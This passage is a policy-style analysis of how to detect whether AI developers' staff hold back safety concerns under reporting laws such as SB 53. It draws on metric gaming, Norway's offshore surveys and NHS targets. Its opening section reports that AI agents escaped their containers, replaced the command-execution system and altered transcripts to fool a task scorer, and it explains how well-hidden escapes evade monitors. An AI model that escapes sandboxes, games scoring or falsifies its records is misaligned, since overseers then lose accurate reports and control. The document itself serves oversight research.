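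### Logs that the agents altered

Agents can interfere with the records of what they did. In its investigation of the July attack, METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places. The agents had broken out of their containers (the closed environments in which they ran) and replaced part of the system that carries out their commands, so an agent could appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead.

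At least 96 transcripts contained changes like this. METR thought the true number was probably higher, because the AI models that searched the transcripts had missed some known cases. All the changes it found were small tests, and as far as it could tell they were meant to fool the program that scored the agents' task, not people. METR studied only agents that had used the unsanctioned message board, so the 7 per cent figure is not an estimate of the rate among ordinary agents. A small fraction of the activity was also missing from the data.

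Altered logs would bias a capture-recapture estimate downwards. An agent that hides its tracks well evades both the monitor and the engineer, so its escape appears on neither list. If agents became better at hiding over time, the estimated total could fall while the real total rose, and staff would still seem to be catching a steady share of escapes.

Some of the agents METR studied considered editing the logs inside their own containers and correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative record. The independent count should therefore use records that the agents cannot change, like the server's log in the invented case.

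### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even if the counts are reliable and staff are reporting a smaller share of what goes wrong, the cause can be hard to identify, as events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 illustrate.

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the dismissals and the way the company talked about them had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone was left guessing what was allowed.

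Korbak, Balesni and Wang gave different accounts of why the company said it dismissed them. Korbak said he was told in conversation, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported the mistake within minutes. All three say they acted within the company's norms, and Balesni called the dismissals a pretext.

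OpenAI denies this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo, shared by OpenAI, in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including keeping an open culture. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the specific reasons for the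 firings.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, or confirm the chilling effect. The evidence for it is the word of three people who had just lost their jobs, though they had recently worked alongside the colleagues they describe. But there could be a chilling effect even if OpenAI was justified in every dismissal, because employees who believe the letter, or are unsure, may become more careful.

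If they did, the cause would not be a reporting law. The fear in the letter is of losing a job over contact with outsiders, not of creating evidence or starting a 15-day deadline. Either fear would lower a flag count in much the same way.

Dates help only a little in separating the law's effect from other causes. SB 53 had been in force for nine months by October, so it would be a poor explanation for a fall that began that month. But OpenAI's staff also experienced the July attack, California's subpoenas in September and its lawsuit in November, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. If someone measured the New York law's effect by comparing the last quarter of 2026 with the first quarter of 2027, the baseline would be months in which people may already have been unusually cautious, so the law could appear to have had no effect.

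### Why comparing companies fails

Comparing companies that a law covers with similar ones it doesn't works badly for frontier AI, because the reporting laws are aimed at all the leading developers. The other companies are smaller, are based abroad, or do not train frontier models, so their flags would differ for reasons unrelated to the law.

Comparing states doesn't help much to isolate the law's effect, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois share one definition and a large developer may have to comply with all three. Its engineers write the same kind of tickets regardless of state. The $500 million revenue threshold separates companies with heavier obligations from the rest, but there are so few frontier developers that there may be none just below it to use as a comparison.

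The alternative is to look for differences within one company, where staff, managers and recent events are the same. A reporting duty should affect some concerns more than others, affect writing more than speech, and have more effect near the point where a concern reaches the lawyers. General fear is less likely to produce these differences.

### Concerns inside and outside the law's scope

One contrast is between flags whose subject could plausibly lead to a report and flags whose subject could not. This division is more useful than the full legal definition, which very few flags will ever meet. The first group includes signs that a model deceived its developer, a loss of control, and an attempt to steal model weights. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a service that keeps crashing normally belongs in the second.

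Suppose a developer records 200 flags on subjects a law covers and 200 on other subjects in the year before the law begins. The next year, covered flags fall by 40 per cent, to 120, and other flags fall by 10 per cent, to 180. The 10 per cent fall represents the effect of everything that influenced both kinds, such as a nervous mood or a hiring freeze. Without the law, covered flags would presumably have fallen by 10 per cent too, to 180. The developer recorded 120, so 60 are missing, a third of the number expected.

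The approximate 95 per cent range for that one-third fall is 10 to 51 per cent. For a developer with a tenth as many flags, the range would include both a large rise and a large fall, so the comparison would be useless.

The calculation assumes that without the law both kinds of flag would have changed in the same proportion. An analyst can check whether they moved together in earlier quarters. The assumption would fail if engineers had fixed the hole behind most of the escapes that year, since covered flags would then fall because there was less to report. Comparing reports with an independent count of events avoids this problem. For example, if staff reported 30 of 90 monitored events on covered subjects before the law and 15 of 90 after it, but 30 of 90 and then 27 of 90 on other subjects, a repair would not explain the drop well, because these are shares of events that did happen.

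A harder problem is spillover, where the law also changes flags outside its scope. Lawyers who tell engineers to be careful in writing seldom limit the advice to the fourth category of SB 53. If the law caused all of the 10 per cent fall in the other flags, its full effect on covered flags is a 40 per cent fall, but the estimate from the comparison is only 33 per cent. In the extreme case, where the law makes people equally quiet about everything, the comparison shows no effect.

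Spillover can also exaggerate the result. Suppose 20 of the 180 flags on other subjects in the second year were really about deception, but somebody had filed them as logging faults. The true figures are then 140 for deception and 160 for other subjects, and the gap shrinks from a third to about an eighth. Refiling those 20 flags may well be legal filtering, but the company would be keeping the concerns and hiding their subject, which is a different problem from silence. Reviewers should therefore sort flags by the first message, not by the category on the final ticket.

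A more distant comparison, such as complaints about slow laptops, reduces spillover but is less fair, since laptop complaints don't depend on how models behave. It would be sensible to use several comparison groups at different distances from the law and see whether the fall shrinks with distance.

A change in the law would give a cleaner test. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would extend the law to some break-ins to other companies' systems. If California adopts something like it, the law would start covering concerns about such break-ins on a known date, while its coverage of other concerns stayed the same. A developer could start collecting baseline data for that comparison now.

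### Written and spoken concerns

A second contrast is between written and spoken channels. A lawyer who worries about evidence wants less in writing but has little reason to object to a conversation. An employee who worries about being dismissed may avoid both. The next table gives three invented explanations for the same fall in written flags, from 70 to 45. The figures for spoken and unspoken concerns would have to come from a confidential survey, because no record of them exists.

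| What staff did with their concerns | Before | After, if legal caution is the cause | After, if general fear is the cause | After, if fewer things went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put them in writing | 70 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Raised them only aloud | 20 | 43 | 15 | 13 |
| Raised them with nobody | 10 | 12 | 40 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 64 |

Real results would be messier. A team that moves back into the same office will talk more and write less, even without any legal influence. Comparing safety concerns with ordinary product faults can help here too. If people have also started to discuss product faults aloud, the office move is the more likely cause. The dismissals at OpenAI would probably produce something like the pattern in the fourth column, with a further drop in what staff tell outside evaluators.

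### Flags just below the line

The last contrast uses the threshold at which flags go to the lawyers. Economists who study taxes look for bunching, an unusually large number of people reporting income just below the point where a higher tax begins. The equivalent at a developer is an unusually large number of flags graded one level below that threshold.

In the earlier example, grade 3 gained 20 of a developer's 400 flags after a law and grade 4 lost 20. The rise in grade 3 is only five percentage points as a share of all 400 flags, and chance could just about explain it. Among the 100 flags at those two grades, the share at grade 4 falls from 40 to 20 per cent, with a plausible range for the fall of about 8 to 32 points. Comparing only the grades on either side of the line gives a clearer answer because the other 300 flags add noise.

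Bunching just below the grade that sends flags to the lawyers is some evidence of cause as well as of filtering, since a general fall in morale wouldn't be expected to have an effect only at that border. But it shows only that people avoid sending flags to the lawyers, which they might do because the form takes an hour to fill in. If ordinary product faults require a similar form at the same grade but don't bunch below it, tedium is a weaker explanation.

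A company can also test this by changing the grade at which flags go to the lawyers. If it starts sending them grade 3 flags and the cluster then appears at grade 2, the graders are responding to the threshold rather than to the events.

### The data that would settle each question

To tell whether flags fell because there were fewer events or because staff reported fewer of them, an analyst needs the staff list, the machine list and their overlap for every quarter, split by subject. The same version of the monitor has to produce every machine list. A better monitor finds more events and, depending on which ones it adds, can make staff seem better or worse at reporting even if their habits haven't changed.

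Planted events would be stronger evidence still. Suppose a small group inside the company arranged 50 harmless sandbox escapes each year, and staff wrote up 30 of them in one year and 15 in the next. Because the group would know the total, it could measure the drop in reporting without estimating how many events occurred or assuming that two lists were independent. If half of the planted events looked like deception and half like a routine fault, and both kinds were equally easy to notice, comparing how often staff wrote up each kind would also help show whether the law caused the drop. But engineers may resent the drills, or start to assume that a real escape is another drill. The company would also have to make sure that a drill never ended up in a report to California.

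To tell whether the law caused a fall in flags, the analyst needs monthly counts by subject, channel and grade, starting at least a year before the law, and the dates of events such as layoffs, dismissals, lawsuits, changes to the ticketing system and the lawyers' first training session. A fall that begins with the training session, is largest for covered subjects and written channels, and is steepest just above the lawyers' threshold would be hard to explain by anything but the law. If the fall is similar across all subjects, channels and grades, general fear is the better guess, although wide spillover from the law could look the same.

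For SB 53, the 2025 part of that series may exist only in the companies' own files. Surveys can't recover it, since few people will remember how freely they spoke in the spring of 2025. Old agent logs are more promising, because a developer that kept them could run its current monitor on the logs from both years and compare the results with each year's tickets. OpenAI's coding monitor may also have started early enough to help. If the figure of roughly five months of operation dates from March 2026, the monitor started in about October 2025 and produced its first alerts a few months before the law took effect.

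## Who could collect the measures, and how a developer could game them

Developers hold almost all of the tickets, drafts, chats and agent logs that could reveal legal filtering. A developer that filters its flags has a reason to influence what anyone collecting these records finds.

The table compares five possible collectors. Legal power here means the power to make a developer hand over records.

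| Collector | Example | Access to records | Legal power | Independence | Trust of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own auditors or board | OpenAI's Compliance team | Full, probably including lawyers' messages | None beyond an employer's authority | Low | Depends on what happened to earlier flags |
| Regulator | Norway's offshore safety regulator | As much as the law allows | High | High | Good if answers stay confidential, lower if staff fear penalties |
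| Outside evaluator | METR at Anthropic | Wide, but only by agreement | None | Medium | Largely untested |
| Body run by or for staff | AIWI | Only what staff pass on | None | High, but it campaigns | Probably the highest among worried staff |
| Outside graders | Future of Life Institute | Published text and companies' own answers | None | High | Little contact with staff |

### The company's own auditors

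Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they usually report to its board. They could read every ticket, draft and chat. They could probably also read the lawyers' messages without waiving privilege, because the messages would stay inside the company. They are more likely than any other collector to find out why someone changed a warning, but they are also the least likely to publish what they find.

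It matters whom the auditors report to, because if a company's lawyers had caused the filtering, auditors who reported to them would have to tell their own bosses so. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers who oversees the handling of whistleblowers' reports, OpenAI named its board or audit committee, its compliance or legal department, and HR, while xAI named only its compliance or legal department.

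Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised this conflict of interest about OpenAI's earlier policy, which sent reports through the legal team that would also have to defend the company. The revised policy of January 2026 makes Compliance responsible. A press report quoted by AIWI found that OpenAI fully or partly adopted eight of the 13 changes AIWI recommended, but AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* lists three remaining weaknesses. The policy's protections against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding. The policy also does not clearly separate the reporting system from Legal, HR and executives, and it does not promise that the company won't use privilege to keep an investigation out of court.

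Internal auditors are well placed to preserve the data, even if someone else interprets it. They could save a copy of every ticket index each month with little effort, and an outsider could check the copies years later.

### Norway's offshore survey

In the late 1990s, unions and the authorities in Norway feared that offshore oil work was becoming as dangerous as it had been in the 1970s, while company managers said that safety had never been better. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) describes how the safety regulator, now called Havtil, responded by starting its own project to measure risk. The project, known as RNNP, began in 1999 and has published a report every year since 2001. The Safety Forum, which includes unions, employers and authorities, approves each report and any change of method.

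Every two years the regulator also surveys everyone working offshore. Havtil (2026) reports that 6,349 people answered between 13 October and 23 November 2025, rating 39 statements about safety at their workplace. One statement is that they feel pressure not to report injuries or other incidents that might "mess up the statistics". Answers to this statement were among those that improved most between 2023 and 2025. An AI developer's staff could rate almost the same statement, with "mess up the statistics" changed to "create legal risk".

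The regulator keeps employers away from the completed forms. According to *Infoskriv om RNNP spørreskjemaundersøkelse* (2017), a letter to managers and union officials, workers could post their form to a research institute or put it in a box that a contact person sealed and returned to the institute. Most people now answer online.

Havtil's *What do we know about the risk level in the petroleum sector* explains that the regulator combines survey answers with records of near misses, tests of safety equipment and in-depth studies, and uses the results to plan its inspections. In 2017, workers' views of the safety culture got worse while the indicators for major accidents improved. Havtil's *RNNP*, a summary of that year's survey, says the regulator followed up with interviews in the field and found more employees worried that recent changes had unintentionally increased the risks.

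Vinnem writes that both sides quickly accepted the first figures as objective facts. He helped design the method and edited the reports for a decade, so this is an insider's view, but the project has lasted 25 years with support from both unions and employers. Its main weakness is its low response rate. In 2023 the regulator sent 28,225 paper forms and got 5,461 answers, or 19 per cent. The rate has fallen gradually since 2001, while the questionnaire has grown to eight pages. Vinnem also suspects that few contractors answer or get the chance to, which would be a serious gap at AI developers that hire contractors to test their models.

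Norway has one regulator and a large workforce with strong unions, while California has a handful of developers, and few of their engineers belong to a union. Several states could still share one questionnaire, as Norway and Britain already do for divers, according to Havtil's *Survey about "Trends in risk level in the North Sea petroleum activity"*.

### What California can and cannot learn

California's Office of Emergency Services learns much less about developers than Havtil does about oil companies. The only regular reports it receives under SB 53 are large developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and developers can choose any reasonable schedule for sending them.

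The Office could learn from a series of summaries which risks a company says it has assessed, what the company concluded and whether its conclusions changed. It could compare a reassuring summary with an incident report from the same months and with reports from the public. Members of the public can use the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

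The Office could not learn how many concerns staff raised, who reworded or downgraded them, or which ones never reached the people who wrote the assessment. The Act does not require a summary to mention staff concerns, and the text in AGORA gives the Office no power to demand the documents a summary is based on. The Office's yearly report to the Legislature must cover critical safety incidents but does not have to cover the summaries, so the public may never learn what the summaries contained.

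The Attorney General can do more, because the Act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that left out a serious warning might break this rule, but the state would need the original warning to prove it. The state could subpoena the company's records, as it did with OpenAI in September 2026, or an employee could disclose the warning. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects, which makes such a disclosure less likely.

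ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The November 2026 Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues is more hopeful. It calls SB 53 a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. It also says California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI, and that early decisions, such as how to sort incident information, will shape the state's approach for years.

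For legal filtering, ARI's description fits current practice better. California trusts developers to pass on what their staff tell them, and no public body appears to check routinely whether they do.

The Carnegie report's list of contributors suggests that few people have the expertise to do the checking. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one adviser works at OpenAI. Hiring from this group brings the state useful knowledge, but it could also make employees wonder how independent a regulator is.

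A developer could voluntarily give California more information, without a new law, by using its published safety framework to promise yearly counts of staff concerns and their outcomes. The Attorney General could then enforce that promise under SB 53. If the developer later withdrew the promise, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### Evaluators and staff bodies

Embedded evaluators can see far more than California does, but only while the developer allows them in. ARI has proposed that accredited private verifiers check developers' compliance under government supervision and carry out examinations that the government orders. These verifiers would depend less on a company's goodwill, especially if the company did not choose them.

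Staff may be franker with an organisation that works for them. Karl Koch founded AIWI in Berlin after consultations with more than 100 governance researchers and insiders, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Since late 2024, its Third Opinion service has anonymously connected concerned insiders with independent experts. AIWI has also published the stories of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from inside AI and large technology companies. These accounts could show that filtering happens, but they come only from people who chose to come forward, so their number is weak evidence of how common it is.

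AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. The core version takes five minutes. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for. The ethics board at Coventry University approved the questions.

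Complete anonymity makes it difficult to tell whether respondents work at these companies. AIWI plans to recruit through routes it can verify, include trivial questions only an insider could answer, and look for suspicious patterns in how people fill in the form. On its page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous engineer would want to know what AIWI records.

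AIWI does not compare companies in its survey, partly so that nobody has a reason to make their employer look good or bad. As a result, the survey can't show that filtering increased at a particular developer.

AIWI cannot demand records either. Transformer reports that one AI company responded to AIWI's campaign for published whistleblowing policies with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI also wants companies to publish statistics on how often staff use internal channels and what happens to their reports, which Koch calls "Level 2 transparency". These statistics would give outsiders several of the counts they lack. As of late 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing them.

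### Grading the published policy

The Future of Life Institute's whistleblowing indicator has 16 multiple-choice questions, which companies answer about themselves. The questions cover who can report, to whom, how the company protects anonymity, how quickly it responds and which forms of retaliation it forbids. In a question about the policy's scope, one answer option is pressure to "suppress safety concerns", which comes close to legal filtering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies covered such pressure. xAI said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations.

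The answers can expose weak policies. OpenAI and xAI both said that they set no specific deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. But some questions hardly distinguish the companies. On independence, all four that answered chose the most favourable option, that the people who handle reports can start investigations, even into senior managers, and hire outside experts without approval. None of the 16 questions covers how many reports a company received, how many it investigated or how long it took.

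OpenAI's exit agreements show how far practice can differ from a written policy. A grader who had seen only the company's policy on raising concerns would not have learned about them. When OpenAI published that policy in October 2024, it said it had long had one. But according to AIWI's case study, until May 2024 it had pressed departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreement. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, and the terms became public. OpenAI then dropped the clauses and promised that nobody would lose their shares.

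A blank entry is just as hard to interpret. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records "No information found" for Google DeepMind's framework for reporting serious incidents. The company may have had a good private procedure or none. Stelling and colleagues used a more detailed method with 65 weighted criteria, but they too graded what companies had promised.

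Graders are most useful when a company has promised to publish something, because anyone can see whether it did. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). A grader could just as easily check whether a company had kept a promise to publish yearly counts of flags, but couldn't tell whether the company had counted honestly.

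### Health targets and injury records

In the early 2000s, the British government gave every NHS organisation in England a yearly star rating, which depended on targets. One target, dating from 1996, required ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts still managed only 40 per cent. The target began to count towards the ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust had reached almost 70 per cent.

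Part of the improvement was false. Bevan and Hood (2006) cite an inspection which found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In uncorrected data, the number of calls fell fairly smoothly as response times got longer, but the corrected data had a spike at eight minutes.

Hospitals had to see emergency patients within four hours. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them in time. In 2004–05, 96 per cent of patients were officially seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a separate survey said they had been. Two years earlier, 69 per cent of patients had said so, so some of the improvement was probably real.

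Bevan and Hood argue that when an organisation meets a target, the people in charge cannot tell which of four things has happened. All may be well, or performance may have suffered where nobody measured it. The organisation may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or it may have manipulated the data. If a developer reports a steady 400 flags a year, its staff may be as open as ever. But contractors outside the count may have gone quiet, engineers may be filing trivial tickets, or someone may have changed the figures.

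No one systematically audited the English data. Bevan and Hood note that a suspicious reader might think this was deliberate, because the officials who could have looked for gaming also benefited from good results. The board of an AI developer has a similar interest in hearing that its staff speak freely.

American employers keep their own records of workplace injuries, and accurate records can cost them money. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, drew on a survey of health practitioners who treat injured workers and found that 53 per cent had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries or illnesses. One described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one certified that the injury needed only first aid, which meant the company did not have to record it.

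More than a third of the practitioners had felt pressure to give insufficient treatment for the same reason, according to Safety+Health's *An 'alarming' report*. Some of the pressure came from workers who feared for their jobs or stood to lose bonuses tied to low injury rates, and some came from employers who feared higher insurance costs or losing bids for contracts. Center for Effective Government's *OSHA Misses Injuries and Illnesses, GAO Says* reports that 67 per cent of practitioners had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury.

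These practitioners' impressions don't measure how many injuries are missing from the records, but they suggest how a developer might keep flags away from its lawyers. For example, a manager could ask one reviewer after another for a severity grade until somebody gave a low one. GAO recommended that the government's auditors always interview workers and reduce the delay between an injury and the audit. Both recommendations would suit an audit of flags, since engineers move teams and forget details.

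### Padding the count and changing the definition

A developer can inflate its flag count by encouraging trivial tickets. The invented developer's flags fell from 400 to 220, of which 175 were near misses and 45 were harmful events. If managers persuade staff to file 180 extra tickets about harmless oddities, and the company counts them as near misses, the total returns to 400. The ratio of near misses to harmful events also rises from 3.9 to 7.9, not far from the original 9.

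A developer would find it harder to restore the share of monitored events that staff also reported, because padding tickets match no alert. An outsider could also read a random sample of 50 of the 400 tickets, and about 22 of the 50 would be padding. One person reading five tickets a day would need two weeks. This check also requires a rule for what counts as trivial, and engineers who see their flags dismissed as trivial may raise fewer.

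Changing the definition of a near miss is a subtler way to game the measure, because there may be a good reason for the change. The share of emergency calls that English ambulance trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 to over 50 per cent, so the same target covered very different calls. An AI developer could count a sandbox escape as a near miss only if the agent reached customer data.

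A collector could measure the effect of a changed definition by keeping the old one for another year and having reviewers sort the same random sample of tickets under both. If 30 of 100 tickets are near misses under the old definition and 12 under the new one, the change alone accounts for a 60 per cent fall. The reviewers would have to sort the tickets twice, sometimes using an old definition that deserved replacing. Keeping every severity grade a ticket ever received, instead of only the last, would expose a manager who kept asking for new grades until one was low. The software change would be minor, but reviewers may hesitate to give a frank grade that stays on file.

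### Coaching and timing a survey

Managers who know the date of a speak-up survey can prepare for it, as English hospitals did for the weeks when they knew they would be measured. They might hold a reassuring meeting a few days before, or remind staff that poor results would hurt the company. They might also schedule the survey just after bonuses and just before layoffs.

Inviting a random twelfth of staff each month would leave the developer no single date to prepare for. At a developer with 800 technical staff, if half of those invited reply, each month would bring about 33 answers, with a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points either way. Pooling six months of answers would reduce that to about 7 points, but a sudden change would take months to show up clearly.

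Interviews with former staff are another check, because these people no longer depend on their managers. A few months after they leave, an outsider could ask them the same questions about events. But few people leave, and some of those who do are angry with the company for other reasons. The interviews also work only if exit agreements allow people to talk.

### Keeping the real discussion elsewhere

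Phone calls and chats that delete themselves leave no record for auditors to review. SB 53 does little to prevent this. Its only retention rule requires developers to keep any text they redact from documents they must publish for five years. A developer could go further by keeping safety teams' chats for two years and requiring a short note after every call about a safety concern. But longer storage would make any leak more damaging and create more evidence for lawsuits, which would give the company's lawyers another reason to recommend phone calls.

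Planted concerns could show where warnings get lost without relying on old messages. A small group inside the company would ask a few engineers to raise realistic but invented concerns, then follow each one to its final grade. Half might involve deception by a model, and half an equally serious fault that no reporting law covers. If 5 of 12 deception concerns reached executives, compared with 10 of 12 others, the difference could still be due to chance, but 10 of 24 compared with 20 of 24 probably would not be. As with planted escapes, the tests would waste some time, and staff might mistake a real warning for a test.

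A developer could hide a safety flag without deleting it by copying in lawyers and claiming legal privilege. To prevent this, the company could require engineers to record the facts in an ordinary ticket before anyone asks for legal advice. It could also pay a retired judge to read a sample of the withheld documents and report only how many contained no legal advice. The company might fear that showing the judge these documents would waive privilege, so it would probably want a court order or an agreement with the regulator first. Unprivileged tickets also carry the legal risk that leads companies to filter flags, so some managers would ask engineers to call them before writing a ticket.

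A developer can also keep candid discussion out of the channel its auditors read. Engineers argue about a sandbox escape in a private group, agree on a calm description and file that description in the system the auditors read. Reading more tickets would not reveal this, but auditors could work backwards from repairs. Suppose the auditors choose 40 code changes that closed security holes in a sandbox and find an earlier flag for only 22. They would then ask the engineers who fixed the other 18 holes how they learned about them. Some engineers will have found the hole while reading code, but others may mention a chat group that was missing from the company's list.

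Auditors should choose which code changes to check, and when, without warning the developer. In 2002, spot checks of waiting-time data at 41 English hospital trusts found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, although the errors were not necessarily gaming. Unannounced checks interrupt work, and checking repairs requires access to source code, which AI developers guard closely.

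### Paired measures without penalties

Each countermeasure makes one tactic harder but may push a developer towards another. Collectors can reduce this problem by publishing measures in pairs, chosen so that a developer would find it hard to improve both without becoming more open.

| A developer could improve this by gaming | This would probably not improve with it | Innocent reason for the mismatch |
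|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | Share of monitored events that staff reported | Staff are flagging something the monitor does not cover |
| Near-miss ratio | Near-miss ratio under the old definition | The old definition is out of date |
| Speak-up survey scores | Response rate, and answers from former staff | People who leave are unhappier in general |
| Share of flags with a low severity grade | Number of urgent repairs | Some minor faults are quick to fix |
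| Share of audited tickets with no problems | Share of repairs with an earlier flag | Engineers find many holes by reading code |

A determined developer could game both measures in a pair, but it would need more people to cooperate, and any of them might disclose the gaming.

Tying bonuses or fines to one of these numbers would make gaming much more attractive, but numbers without consequences are easy to ignore. By March 2003, hospitals in England, which used star ratings, reported almost no patients who had waited more than a year for planned treatment. The share was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Even if gaming explains part of the gap, the ratings probably reduced long waits.

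In 2017, Norway responded to a bad result with interviews instead of a penalty, which is a useful compromise. An AI regulator could do the same when paired measures diverge, and reserve penalties for developers that destroy records or obstruct the interviewers. However, a round of interviews takes months and may end without a clear answer.

### Where the views still part

Supporters of counts would let the company collect the numbers as long as outsiders check them. People who prefer surveys want the questions to come from someone staff trust. Those who want to read the raw records doubt anything the company has prepared for them. Those who want to keep reports confidential think each additional reader makes future reports less frank.

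A blind trial could show which methods detect filtering. Several developers would plant harmless sandbox escapes in 20 teams, without telling the engineers which escapes were real. A coin toss for each team would decide whether its manager, following a script, filtered the flags about planted escapes. To filter a flag, the manager might ask for a phone call, copy in a lawyer, soften the ticket or lower its grade. Four groups of investigators, each using a different method, would then say which teams' flags had been filtered. An investigator who guessed would classify 10 teams correctly on average, and 15 or more only about 2 per cent of the time.

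The trial would deceive staff, so companies would need their general consent beforehand, as some already get for fake phishing emails, and would have to explain everything afterwards. Filtering would also be easier to detect in the trial than in real cases, because a manager following a script has no reason to hide it. A method that failed in the trial would therefore be of little use against a company that was trying to hide something. Counts might well fail, since a few missing tickets in a small team look like ordinary variation.

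This would not settle whether outside readers make engineers write less. Testing that requires the experiment in which only a random half of teams know that auditors will read their tickets.

Testing whether answers depend on who asks the questions would be cheaper. Developers could randomly divide their technical staff into two groups and send both the same survey, with one group receiving it from the company and the other from an outside body that staff helped to choose. Suppose 15 per cent of people with a concern tell the company that someone asked them to move it to a call, while 30 per cent tell the outside body. Detecting this difference would take about 120 people with a concern in each group. If half of the staff reply and 40 per cent of those have had a concern, each group would need about 600 invitations, so several developers would probably have to take part. If the two groups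 gave similar answers, companies could run the survey themselves, and the outside body could spend its money on reading records.
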